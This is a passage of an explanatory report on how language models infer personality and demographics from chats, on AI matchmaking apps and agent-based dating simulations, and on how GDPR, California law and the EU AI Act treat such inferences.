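| Peters and Matz | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Facebook posts | 0.29 on average |
| Peters and colleagues | GPT-4 | Chats with a chatbot | 0.12 to 0.44 on average, depending on its instructions |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | Interviews | 0.25 for the best trait |
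| *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* | GPT-5 mini | Interviews | 0.16 for the best trait |

None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the last two are small, cheap versions. A stronger model might infer more from the same interviews, though no model can recover information that a conversation doesn't contain. But changing one chatbot's instructions made more difference than any change of model in the table.

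### Real chat histories

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, who also took a personality test. The average of 93 conversations each is a much larger sample of how people talk to AI than fifteen turns with a research chatbot. The researchers then used a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, not ChatGPT, to sort people into three classes on each trait.

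The classifiers beat random guessing in several cases, but not all. The best-known result is for extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms when the classifier used conversations about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, as it would be for random guessing among three equal classes, the classifier was right 48% of the time. This was one of many combinations of trait and topic, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck.

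Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a highest accuracy of 61%. If the three classes were equal in size, the predictions would need to correlate at about 0.75 with the questionnaire to reach that accuracy, far above anything else in this field. The classes were probably unequal, in which case always guessing the largest one would already score well.

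News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Unequal classes might also explain this disagreement, because if most people are in the same class, predictions of a trait can be highly accurate but little better than the baseline. Both reports say that longer histories gave better results.

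An AI company could probably do better than these results, since it has far more conversations and much stronger models. But it would still need questionnaire scores from some of its users to know how accurate its inferences were.

### Removing what people say about themselves

One protection is to delete names and personal statements from chats before anyone analyses them. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much this hides in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They inferred country, gender and age rather than personality traits, but personality scores could survive the same kind of deletion. The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats* reports that GPT-4 had already inferred personal details from public Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy in a 2023 study.

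The new study used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages originally collected contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B to remove messages in which people stated facts such as their age, gender, family role or religion. They then asked the same model to infer each person's demographics from the remaining messages.

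They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. For women, precision was 0.76 but recall was only 0.50, meaning the model recognised half of them, so F1 was about 0.6. The figures below are averages of the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Trained model using text features | Llama-3.3-70B |
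|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of the history was enough for at least half of the people whose country or gender the model settled on correctly. The result for age was barely better than the trained model's. Country was partly easy to infer, since most people in this sample who write to ChatGPT in Portuguese will be Brazilian. The filter also did not specifically target clues such as a local currency.

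Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Technical subjects suggested a man. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men.
- Technical skill suggested a Westerner.
- Fluent English suggested an American. When the model named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.
- Modern interests suggested a young person. The model did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

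Among countries, recall was lowest for Pakistan, at 0.53. But some mistakes placed people outside the West. About 12% of the people the model placed in India lived elsewhere.

The same tendencies could distort personality scores. If a model treats a programmer as a young man, it may also score the programmer as reserved and calm, and a sociable woman of 50 who writes code would get the wrong matches. No study described here has tested this directly. Peters and colleagues found few differences in accuracy between demographic groups, but they considered that result preliminary and split participants by age only at 36, which would hide a problem specific to people over 45.

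Chat histories are not always more revealing than other online records. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 of the Indian participants. ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

### What ChatGPT's memory keeps

A chatbot with a memory does some of the profiling by itself. ChatGPT's original memory feature saved short notes about a user and drew on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from 80 users. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. About 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making big career decisions. This broad category included goals and preferences as well as emotions.

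About 84% of the notes were based directly on what the user had said, but others inferred more than that. In an example from InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) reported similar results from 7,051 notes about 766 people in the same four countries as the demographic study. ChatGPT had saved 95% of the notes without being asked. The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", allowing for misspellings, so they may have missed requests worded differently.

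Zaman and Hoque, who focused on health, warn that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. One of their examples, with personal details changed, records that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". But their figures suggest that ChatGPT was fairly selective about recording symptoms. Symptoms were the main subject of 16% of the conversations that disclosed health information, but only 4% of the notes that did. High-risk material made up about 3.6% of both. However, a note can affect every later conversation, even if the user never returns to the original chat.

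The same thing could happen with personality. Someone who talks to ChatGPT mainly during a divorce may leave a record full of worry and anger. If a matching service asked a language model to score that record, the model could mistake a few bad months for high neuroticism. Neither memory study calculated personality scores, so nobody has measured how often this would happen.

These findings concern the older design. According to Zaman and Hoque, OpenAI had made a "Memory Summary" the default by September 2026. Users can now see individual notes only if they switch back to the old system, and the notes no longer seem to appear in users' exported data. Both studies relied on such exports, so they may be harder to repeat on the new design.

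## Matchmaking by language model, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several matchmaking companies have replaced the questionnaire with a conversation with a language model. Some also let software versions of two users talk to each other before the users meet.

Most of these companies arrange dates, while the friendship apps have mostly kept older methods. Timeleft seats strangers together after a questionnaire, 222 also learns from users' ratings of earlier meetings, and Bumble BFF lets users choose each other. In KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*, Celeste Amadon, co-founder of the dating app Known, says she hopes that within ten years the app will also help people find friends and professional contacts.

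### Interviews in place of questionnaires

The dating app Known launched in San Francisco in February 2026. An AI voice interviews each new user about topics such as work, values and past relationships. Song (2026) reports in *AI Dating App* that the interview lasts about 30 minutes and that the software analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as the answers. The app then proposes one person at a time and explains its choice. If both people agree to meet, for a fee of $15, the app books a restaurant, and they can message each other from the morning of the date.

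Amadon says people answer more freely aloud than in writing, which is plausible. But Known has disclosed little about how it uses interviews to match people. A pause before an answer about religion might reflect doubt, tact or a poor phone line, and it is unclear whether the software can distinguish between these causes.

Known's published results are company claims about how many dates take place, and they don't measure whether the couples got on. Amadon told KTVU that users accept half of the dates the app proposes. If the two people decide independently, both would accept a quarter of the time. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports a claim that about 80% of introductions in an early test led to dates. Both figures could be right if the company counted an introduction only once both people had agreed.

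Amata, another AI matchmaker, learns about its users by text chat and charges $20 for a date. Its spokesperson claims about 2,000 first dates a month, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), but the article gives no figure for second dates. Joey AI interviews people by phone. It asked the Axios reporter what time she had got up that day and how often she had talked with her family that week. Such questions may reduce the reference-group effect because people can answer them without comparing themselves with their friends, but one morning is a small sample of a person's behaviour.

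Some users of AI matchmakers complain that the software oversells their matches, repeats their stated preferences back to them or describes different people in similar words (정, 2026, *“이 사람은 어때?”…AI가 이어준 소개팅, 진짜 커플 됐다*, drawing on Wall Street Journal coverage). In the same article, Amadon acknowledges that the software depends on how people present themselves. Overselling also makes these services hard to evaluate. OkCupid's users wrote to each other more when the site falsely told them they were a 90% match, and a persuasive paragraph about a stranger could have the same effect.

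### Tinder and Bumble

Tinder's Chemistry feature gives users a small batch of suggested matches each day. It asks them questions and, if they agree, scans the photos on their phone. According to Global Dating Insights, the scan runs on the phone and produces short descriptions of the user's "vibe", such as travel or fitness. Tinder uploads only selected photos and deletes unused descriptions within 90 days. Face recognition is a separate option. Chemistry combines the scan results with the user's profile, answers and stated preferences.

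Tinder extended Chemistry to the United States and Canada in March 2026 after tests in Australia and New Zealand, according to IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* (2026). Tinder's owner, Match Group, says that the feature uses "deep learning" and leads to more compatible matches, but its statement in NDTV's *Tinder Turns To AI To Keep Users Interested In Swiping* includes no supporting figures. Photos may also mislead, since someone who takes 400 pictures on one holiday and none at home could look like a keen traveller.

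Bumble announced an assistant called Bee in March 2026. Users describe their values, goals, communication style and lifestyle to Bee by text or voice. When Bee identifies two people as compatible, it sends each of them a summary of the reasons, according to The Next Web (2026). In August, Bumble was still testing Bee and had no immediate plans to drop swiping.

AI Magazine (2026) reports that Bee converts what each user has said into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and computes a similarity score for each pair of users. If so, Bee assumes, as eHarmony did in 2000, that similar people suit each other. It would also tend to match people who talk about themselves in similar ways, whether or not they behave alike.

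### Software agents that meet first

After interviewing users, a service must still guess how two of them would get on. In a simulation, a language model plays both people to try to find out. An early app, Teaser AI, let people chat with a potential date's chatbot before contacting the person. Users customised their chatbots by answering questions such as "are you reserved or gregarious?", according to *Robots for Romance*. Teaser AI's makers later replaced it with an ordinary AI matchmaker.

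Volar, another early app, had the chatbots talk to each other. Each day it simulated three conversations of up to ten messages for each user, who could then take over. Its founder told The Washington Times (2024) that most users had taken over within days and that several had started dating in person. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, suggested that a user's AI "concierge" could date other people's concierges so that the user would not have to talk to 600 people. EchoSim, founded in 2026, sends each user's "Echo" on simulated dates. According to the company's profile on F4 Fund's website, it models Echoes on users' attachment and communication styles.

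### How "Love First, Know Later" works

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, published the method in enough detail to examine. Their speed-dating version has three steps:

1. A language model turns a person's profile, including age, interests and what they want in a partner, into a description of 300 to 500 words.
2. A second model plays both people. In each turn it writes a private thought and then a reply, and the other agent sees only the reply.
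3. A third model, the "love observer", reads both descriptions and the conversation. It rates the pair from 0 to 10, considering shared interests, communication, attraction and long-term potential. It can first see ten example couples, five of whom matched.

In one variant, the two agents also rate the date, and the program combines their ratings with the observer's:

compatibility = w₁ × first agent's rating + w₂ × second agent's rating + w₃ × observer's rating

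It learns the three weights from couples whose outcomes are known.

The researchers tested this on records of 8,378 four-minute speed dates from 2002 to 2004, trying to predict which pairs would both say yes. The first column below shows how often a method gave a pair who matched a higher score than a pair who did not. The other columns show F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Correct comparisons, using profiles only | F1, using profiles only | F1, with information from the date |
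|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 61% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Similarity of profiles | 54% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Love observer | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Agents and observer combined | 57% | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Shang and colleagues write that their methods beat the baselines. With profiles only, the observer beat them on F1 score by 0.01, but logistic regression did slightly better on comparisons. The combined method did worse than logistic regression on both measures. The F1 scores may also mean very little, because if half of the couples in the test had matched, a program that predicted a match for every couple would have scored 0.67 too.

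A more basic problem is that a match depends partly on how many people each person appeals to. A method could reach 60% by predicting only who is popular, not who suits whom.

### The divorce test

For long-term relationships, the researchers simulated only a few critical moments, such as a career conflict, a breach of trust or a relative who needs care. A narrator model might describe a job offer 2,000 miles away, let the agents playing the husband and wife react, and then describe how their circumstances change. After six rounds over three such events, the observer rates the likelihood of divorce.

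The data covered 170 couples and 54 survey questions about trust, conflict and shared values. Logistic regression on the survey answers had an F1 score of 0.95 and correctly ranked almost all pairs of one divorced and one married couple. The observer had an F1 score of 0.90 and correctly ranked 92% of these pairs.

The observer also saw the couple's 54 answers, along with those of ten reference couples. It could therefore have reached its score without the simulation, and the researchers did not report a version that left the simulation out. The task was also easier than prediction, because the survey compared people who were already divorced with people who were still married. Divorced people will naturally describe their marriage less favourably. A matchmaker has to predict before the couple have met, when no such answers exist.

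### What the theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues also prove a theorem which they say justifies investing in better agents. Let ε be the largest gap, in any situation, between the probability that an agent does something and the probability that the real person would. Let δ be a limit on how unpredictable people are at critical moments. The error in a couple's compatibility score is then at most

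L₁ε + L₂δ

where L₁ and L₂ are constants. If ε and δ both shrink to zero, the scores become exact.

The theorem requires agents that imitate their people very closely. Suppose a relationship depends on three moments, and each agent does what its person would do 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both agents get all three moments right in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of simulations. The researchers did not measure ε for their agents. The theorem also assumes that a few moments decide how a relationship turns out, and that people behave almost predictably in them.

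The proof also assumes that the observer's rating of a real conversation is correct, a problem that better agents could not fix. It therefore shows that a nearly perfect simulation would get nearly the same rating as the real conversation, but not that the rating predicts whether two people will get on.

Even exact scores would not necessarily produce the best set of couples. The theorem guarantees a stable matching, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. When each couple has a single score, the Stanford students' method of pairing the best match first gives a stable matching, but it still produced some odd pairings.

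### How closely agents follow human preferences

Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, compared agents' preferences with those measured in people. They simulated 50 men and 50 women, basing their ages, incomes, education, family backgrounds, housing and looks largely on Chinese population data. The human preferences came from a statistical model based on a 2023 study in China, which used people's choices between possible partners to measure how much each of these attributes mattered to them.

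Each agent scored the candidates of the opposite sex. The researchers compared its ranking with the human model's using Kendall's tau, the share of candidate pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.70 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 85% of pairs.

| Language model, in groups of ten men and ten women | Men's tau (pairs in the same order) | Women's tau (pairs in the same order) |
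|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.71 (85%) | 0.65 (82%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 (85%) | 0.57 (79%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.67 (83%) | 0.50 (75%) |
| Without instructions about preferences | 0.29 (64%) | 0.40 (70%) |

The prompts for the first three rows described the preferences that the human study had found, telling male agents to put looks first and female agents to put housing and income first. The high figures therefore mostly show that language models can follow instructions. The last row is a better guide to what a model assumes about people when the prompt doesn't describe their preferences.

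These are also average preferences. All the men had the same priorities, so their rankings could differ only through details such as their own ages and incomes. Close agreement with the average man is therefore weak evidence of what Ben in particular wants. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, similarly found that 34 language models ranked 12 profiles, written to be socially attractive, mixed or unattractive, in largely the same order. This agreement is evidence about general appeal, which would count as a partner effect in the speed-dating studies.

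Fan and colleagues then let the agents search for partners. To choose whom to approach, an agent multiplied each candidate's improvement over its current option by its estimate of the chance that the candidate would accept, a simple form of reciprocal recommendation. Learning the chance of acceptance raised the average welfare score only from 55.92 to 56.01, less than the typical difference between runs. In another test, the researchers gave one man at a time what agents had learned in earlier simulations about who tends to accept. Candidates could still refuse him. Of the 50 men, 11 ended up with a partner they ranked higher, 13 with one they ranked lower, and 26 saw no change.

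### Twins checked against real conversations

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of simulated meetings so far. The test used 1,656 video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other, from 1 to 7. The calls were not dates, so the results are more relevant to friendship.

Many people had taken part in several calls, so the researchers could build a "twin" of each person from some of their calls and test it on one it had not seen. A twin was a language model given the person's age, sex, education, Big Five self-ratings and three excerpts of about 400 words from their conversations. For each of 355 test calls, the two people's twins talked four times and privately rated each other. The researchers compared the twins' average rating with how much the real people had liked each other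 on average.

| Information used | Correlation with real liking | Pairs of calls in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.24 | 58% |
| Questionnaires and ratings from earlier calls | 0.33 | 61% |
| The twins' conversation | 0.28 | 59% |
| The real conversation, read by the same language model | 0.32 | 61% |
| A conversation between another pair's twins | -0.04 | 49% |

(The last column assumes that the scores are roughly normal.)

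The twins' conversations clearly contained some information, because it disappeared when the researchers swapped in another pair's conversation. They also added some information beyond questionnaires and earlier ratings, with a correlation of 0.16 after the researchers controlled for both. But the figure of 0.28 comes from a second round, which the researchers ran after seeing the first results and improving the method. In the first round, which they had planned in advance, the figure was 0.23, slightly below the figure for questionnaires.

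The fourth row bears on the theorem because a perfect simulation would reproduce the real conversation, and the model's rating of the real conversation correlated only 0.32 with liking. Better imitation alone would therefore do little to improve predictions of liking here. A stronger model might judge conversations better than the 27-billion-parameter one in this study. But text leaves out tone and facial expressions, and most people gave high ratings (average 6.0), so there was little variation to predict.

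Fine-tuning the twins on people's own speech, to make them sound more like those people, made their conversations worse at predicting liking. The fine-tuned twins also repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls. A small statistical model trained on other real calls raised the correlation to 0.38. It combined a twin's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had felt liked, with the person's questionnaire and earlier ratings.

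### Whether simulation can predict who will click

In their 2017 speed-dating study, Joel and colleagues could predict from questionnaires who was popular and who was choosy, but not who would particularly like whom. Simulation has two possible advantages. Twins can use information that the questionnaires lacked, such as how a person talks, and language models are trained on a vast amount of writing about how people interact, whereas Joel's models were trained only on data from a few hundred students. But a simulation's only information about Anna and Ben comes from their profiles. It can predict what follows from that information, but not chemistry that depends on something else.

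No result so far shows that simulation has succeeded where questionnaires failed. In the twin study, each person appeared in only one test call, so the researchers could not tell whether two people suited each other or were people whom everyone likes. Controlling for earlier ratings removes only part of this problem, because each person had one to three of them. If popularity accounts for a quarter of the variance in ratings, roughly as it did in the speed dates, the average of two earlier ratings would capture only 40% of the differences in popularity. When Ye and colleagues used the twins to predict which person in a pair had liked the other more, the predictions were right for 53% to 54% of pairs, which could have been chance.

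Suppose a twin scores 600 people, the scores correlate 0.28 with liking, and the twin recommends the top three. If the score measures how much that user in particular would like someone, the three would on average be at about the 79th percentile of people the user might meet. If it measures popularity, twins would recommend much the same three people to every user.

A trial could settle the question by having each person meet several others. Researchers could recruit 200 strangers, build a twin of each and simulate every possible pair. They would then randomly assign each person to talk to ten of the others, for a total of 1,000 real conversations. For a pair such as Anna and Ben, they would take the simulated rating and subtract what Anna's twin gives people in general and what Ben's twin generally receives, as Joel and colleagues did with real ratings. If the remainder predicts how much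 Anna likes Ben in particular, simulation can predict something that questionnaires have not. About 800 conversations should be enough to detect a correlation of 0.10.

A service could test whether the simulation's matches lead to friendships by randomly giving new users either those matches or ones based on popularity and shared interests. It would need to introduce both kinds of match with equal enthusiasm, so that users' belief in the match could not explain any difference. It would then count how many pairs in each group were still meeting six months later.

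## Legal and technical limits on inferring traits, 2018 to 2026

Someone who likes a band's page on Facebook agrees to let others know they like the band, but not to let a company score them on neuroticism. This is the main moral objection to inferring traits, and more accurate software would not resolve it. A correct score may reveal something the person wanted to keep private, and an incorrect one misdescribes them to others, so either way they lose some control over how they appear.

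In 2014, Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched Radar, a web app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. It did not notify the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but many Twitter users were angry, and the charity shut Radar down within nine days.

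Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that sharing a fact does not waive the right to privacy over everything that can be inferred from it, because people can only waive a right intentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. Their main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, not realising that an expert could find a rare disorder in it. In their view, a researcher who finds the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her privacy, even though she published the data herself.

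The privacy argument against inferring traits has exceptions, because people can't help drawing some conclusions and a good reason can justify infringing someone's privacy. It also exempts judgements of character, on the grounds that whether someone is wise or modest is for others to decide and is not a private fact. Among personality scores, agreeableness looks like a judgement of character, whereas neuroticism is partly about how often a person feels anxious or sad, which they may be hiding. The argument therefore seems to protect some of the Big Five traits better than others.

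### The case for allowing inference

*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) argues that inferring someone's traits from their behaviour doesn't violate their privacy if the information was obtained legitimately. Suppose Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim finds from public data that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know, but he volunteered the information about the truck and the data was public, so it is hard to see what Tim did wrong.

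Mainz adds that Rumbold and Wilson's view has odd consequences. Under that view, if Tim knew in advance that he couldn't stop himself drawing the conclusion, he might have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones mentioned the truck. This is a good objection to regulating people's thoughts, but a weaker one to regulating a company, which can choose not to build the software.

Mainz's principle also protects companies less than it first appears to, because it covers only legitimately obtained information. It would not excuse Cambridge Analytica, which received data about people who had never used the quiz app. Mainz also suggests that facts may have been obtained by deception if the person asking for them knew that the other person didn't realise what those facts revealed. A matching service could be obtaining information this way if it used a chatbot like the one Peters and colleagues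 tested, which assessed people while appearing to make ordinary conversation.

Inference can also benefit users who agree to it. Beierle and colleagues point out that phone logs could keep a profile up to date without effort from the user. Rumbold and Wilson's argument gives no reason to object if the user understands what the service will infer and wants it to.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their preferences, reliability or behaviour. Personality scoring fits this definition whether the software uses Likes or a questionnaire.

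A company can legally profile people if it has one of six grounds for doing so. A matching service would probably rely on consent, on the need to fulfil its contract with the user, or on its own legitimate interests. The service must also tell people why it is using their data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. This last rule is close to Rumbold and Wilson's position, since permission to use a Like for one purpose does not cover every other use.

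Users have a right to see the personal data a company holds about them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, says in its guidelines that this right covers inferred data, so a user could ask for their trait scores. They can also ask the company to correct their data or, in many cases, delete it. The right to take data to another service is narrower, because it covers only data the user provided. A user could take their questionnaire answers to a rival app but not a neuroticism score calculated from their Likes.

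Inferred scores are difficult to correct in practice. If software gives a user a neuroticism score of 3.8, her best evidence that the score is wrong would be her results on a personality questionnaire. The company could have given her that questionnaire instead of inferring the score.

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Failing to recommend one possible friend would hardly count. Hiding someone from every other user because of an inferred score would be harder to defend, though it is unclear whether even that effect would be significant enough.

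### When a score counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, and to genetic data and biometric data that identifies people. It does not list personality. Companies may process the listed data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

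The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the list of sensitive data broadly in case C-184/20, *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. The declarations included information about the person's spouse or partner, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. A partner's name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. LexBlog reports that the Court concluded data is sensitive if an organisation can reach a sensitive fact from it by "comparison or deduction".

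In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court added that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. This is consistent with the moral objection that the harm doesn't depend on the score being right.

The rulings do not settle how strongly data must be linked to a sensitive fact before the data itself counts as sensitive. A partner's name makes the inference about sexual orientation close to certain, but most links between personality and sensitive facts are weak. If openness had a correlation of -0.2 with conservatism, someone above average in openness would have about a 56% chance of being less conservative than average. If that were enough, almost any fact about a person would be sensitive. A Big Five score is therefore probably not sensitive by itself, but it becomes sensitive if a company uses it to estimate someone's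 politics or mental health.

The data used to calculate a personality score may be more sensitive than the score itself. A service that collects Likes to measure extraversion could also use them to infer sexual orientation, as Kosinski and colleagues did.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification*, the Commission dropped this limit from its final proposal. The proposal included a new conditional exception for developing and operating AI systems, and changes meant to stop people abusing the right of access.

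The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. An early compromise text among the member states dropped that proposal, along with proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition but would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and the two institutions still have to negotiate, so the GDPR's existing rules on profiling and sensitive data remain in force in December 2026.

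### California's law and the Digital Services Act

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 is more explicit about personality. It counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, "psychological trends", attitudes or intelligence, among other things. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally. Businesses don't have to disclose trade secrets, so a company might have to show Anna her neuroticism score but not the formula behind it.

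People can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information. The right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information collected from the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced an inferred score itself rather than collected it. The law leaves out many small companies. It mainly applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

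The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. For friend suggestions, this might be a list of new members in random order. Suggestions based on mutual friends probably wouldn't qualify, since they use a person's data to predict whom they might want to know. A personality matcher would have little to offer without profiling, but the friendship apps are too small for this rule to apply.

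### What the AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act treats personality scoring differently depending on its purpose.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits | Illegal since February 2025 |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or inferred personality over time, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to their behaviour | Illegal since February 2025 |
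| Inferring emotions from faces or voices at work or in education | Illegal since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Scoring job applicants | High-risk, with strict rules from 2 December 2027 |
| Matching friends using a questionnaire, Likes or text | Neither illegal nor high-risk |

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including those covering job applicants, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. The amendment also added prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

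A friend matcher could still break the second rule in the table if it sold agreeableness scores to landlords who then refused flats to people with low scores. The scores would then cause harm in a setting unrelated to the behaviour they were inferred from. The Act also prohibits using manipulative techniques or exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That list does not include loneliness or neuroticism, so the Act may not protect users from messages designed to exploit their loneliness.

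The Act regulates biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by physical or behavioural data such as the sound of a voice, and its introduction mentions personality traits as a possible category. If Known, the dating app that analyses hesitations and laughter in voice interviews, offered this analysis in Europe, it would probably have to tell users about it. If it used those sounds to infer emotions, the high-risk rules would also apply from December 2027. Neither requirement would apply if it inferred the same traits from a typed conversation.

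### A right to reasonable inferences

These laws mostly regulate how companies collect and use data, and give people little power to challenge the conclusions. Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, give the example that a company could infer susceptibility to depression from how someone uses Facebook. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before making such an inference, a company would have to explain:

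- why the data is an acceptable basis for it
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

A service that matched friends on traits inferred from Likes would struggle to meet the last two requirements, because the evidence that similar personalities make people friends is weak and the inferred scores are imprecise. A neuroticism score could threaten someone's privacy even if, as the company might argue, an introduction is not an important decision.

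According to Mainz, the Inference Principle contradicts the views of Wachter and Mittelstadt, among others. If drawing a conclusion from legitimate data violates no right, it is unclear why a company should have to justify the conclusion in advance. One answer is that a law can prevent harm without treating every inference as a violation of privacy. Food companies, for example, have to show that their ingredients are safe even though selling food violates nobody's rights.

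The practical objections are harder to answer. Regulators would have to decide how much accuracy to require, and the answer would differ between advertising and matching. Companies would also resist disclosure, as eHarmony did. A rule about accuracy alone could encourage more surveillance, because software usually becomes more accurate with more data. A company could meet the standard by reading private messages as well as Likes. The first of the three requirements is meant to prevent this, but people disagree about which data is acceptable.

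### Asking, showing and hiding

The simplest safeguard is to give users a questionnaire, which they can decline to answer, instead of inferring their traits. A questionnaire takes a few minutes to complete, and some users answer carelessly or flatter themselves.

A service that infers traits can show users their scores and let them make corrections. This gives people a practical way to use their legal rights, and the corrections could reveal where the software is wrong. But users may change an accurate score because they dislike it, or accept an inaccurate one because a computer produced it. Some may also be upset to read that they are highly neurotic.

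*Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences About Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2017) proposed a narrower form of control, a "cloaking device" that identifies which Likes are responsible for an inference so that the user can hide them from the software. Suppose software labels people highly neurotic if their Likes add up to more than 1 point. Anna's 60 Likes add up to 1.15, and the two with the most weight contribute 0.12 and 0.08. If she hides those two, her total falls to 0.95 and she loses the label.

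Chen and colleagues found that users could usually remove an inference by hiding only a small share of their Likes, and that false inferences were easier to remove than true ones. But they showed that a company could force users to hide far more by making a simple change to its model, so the method depends on the company's cooperation.

Cloaking also works better for labels than for matching. After Anna hides the two Likes, the service still gives her a neuroticism score and matches her as a slightly calmer person. If she wants to keep her neuroticism private, the service should leave that trait out when it matches her.

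### Matching on the user's device

If scores stay on users' phones, the company has no central database to sell or lose. Beierle and colleagues suggested having phones compare their owners' behaviour directly. However, if one phone simply sends its owner's data to the other, a stranger receives that data. Beierle and colleagues left the problem of comparing users without sharing all the sensitive data to future work.

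Cryptography can solve part of this problem. As early as 1985, Baldwin and Gramlich published a protocol that could reveal mutual attraction without relying on a trusted server. For trait scores, two phones can use encryption that allows addition and multiplication by known numbers without decrypting anything. The squared distance between Anna's scores a and Ben's scores b is

Σ(aₖ - bₖ)² = Σaₖ² - 2Σaₖbₖ + Σbₖ²

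The calculation has three steps:

1. Anna's phone encrypts her five scores and the sum of their squares, and sends them to Ben's phone, which can't read them.
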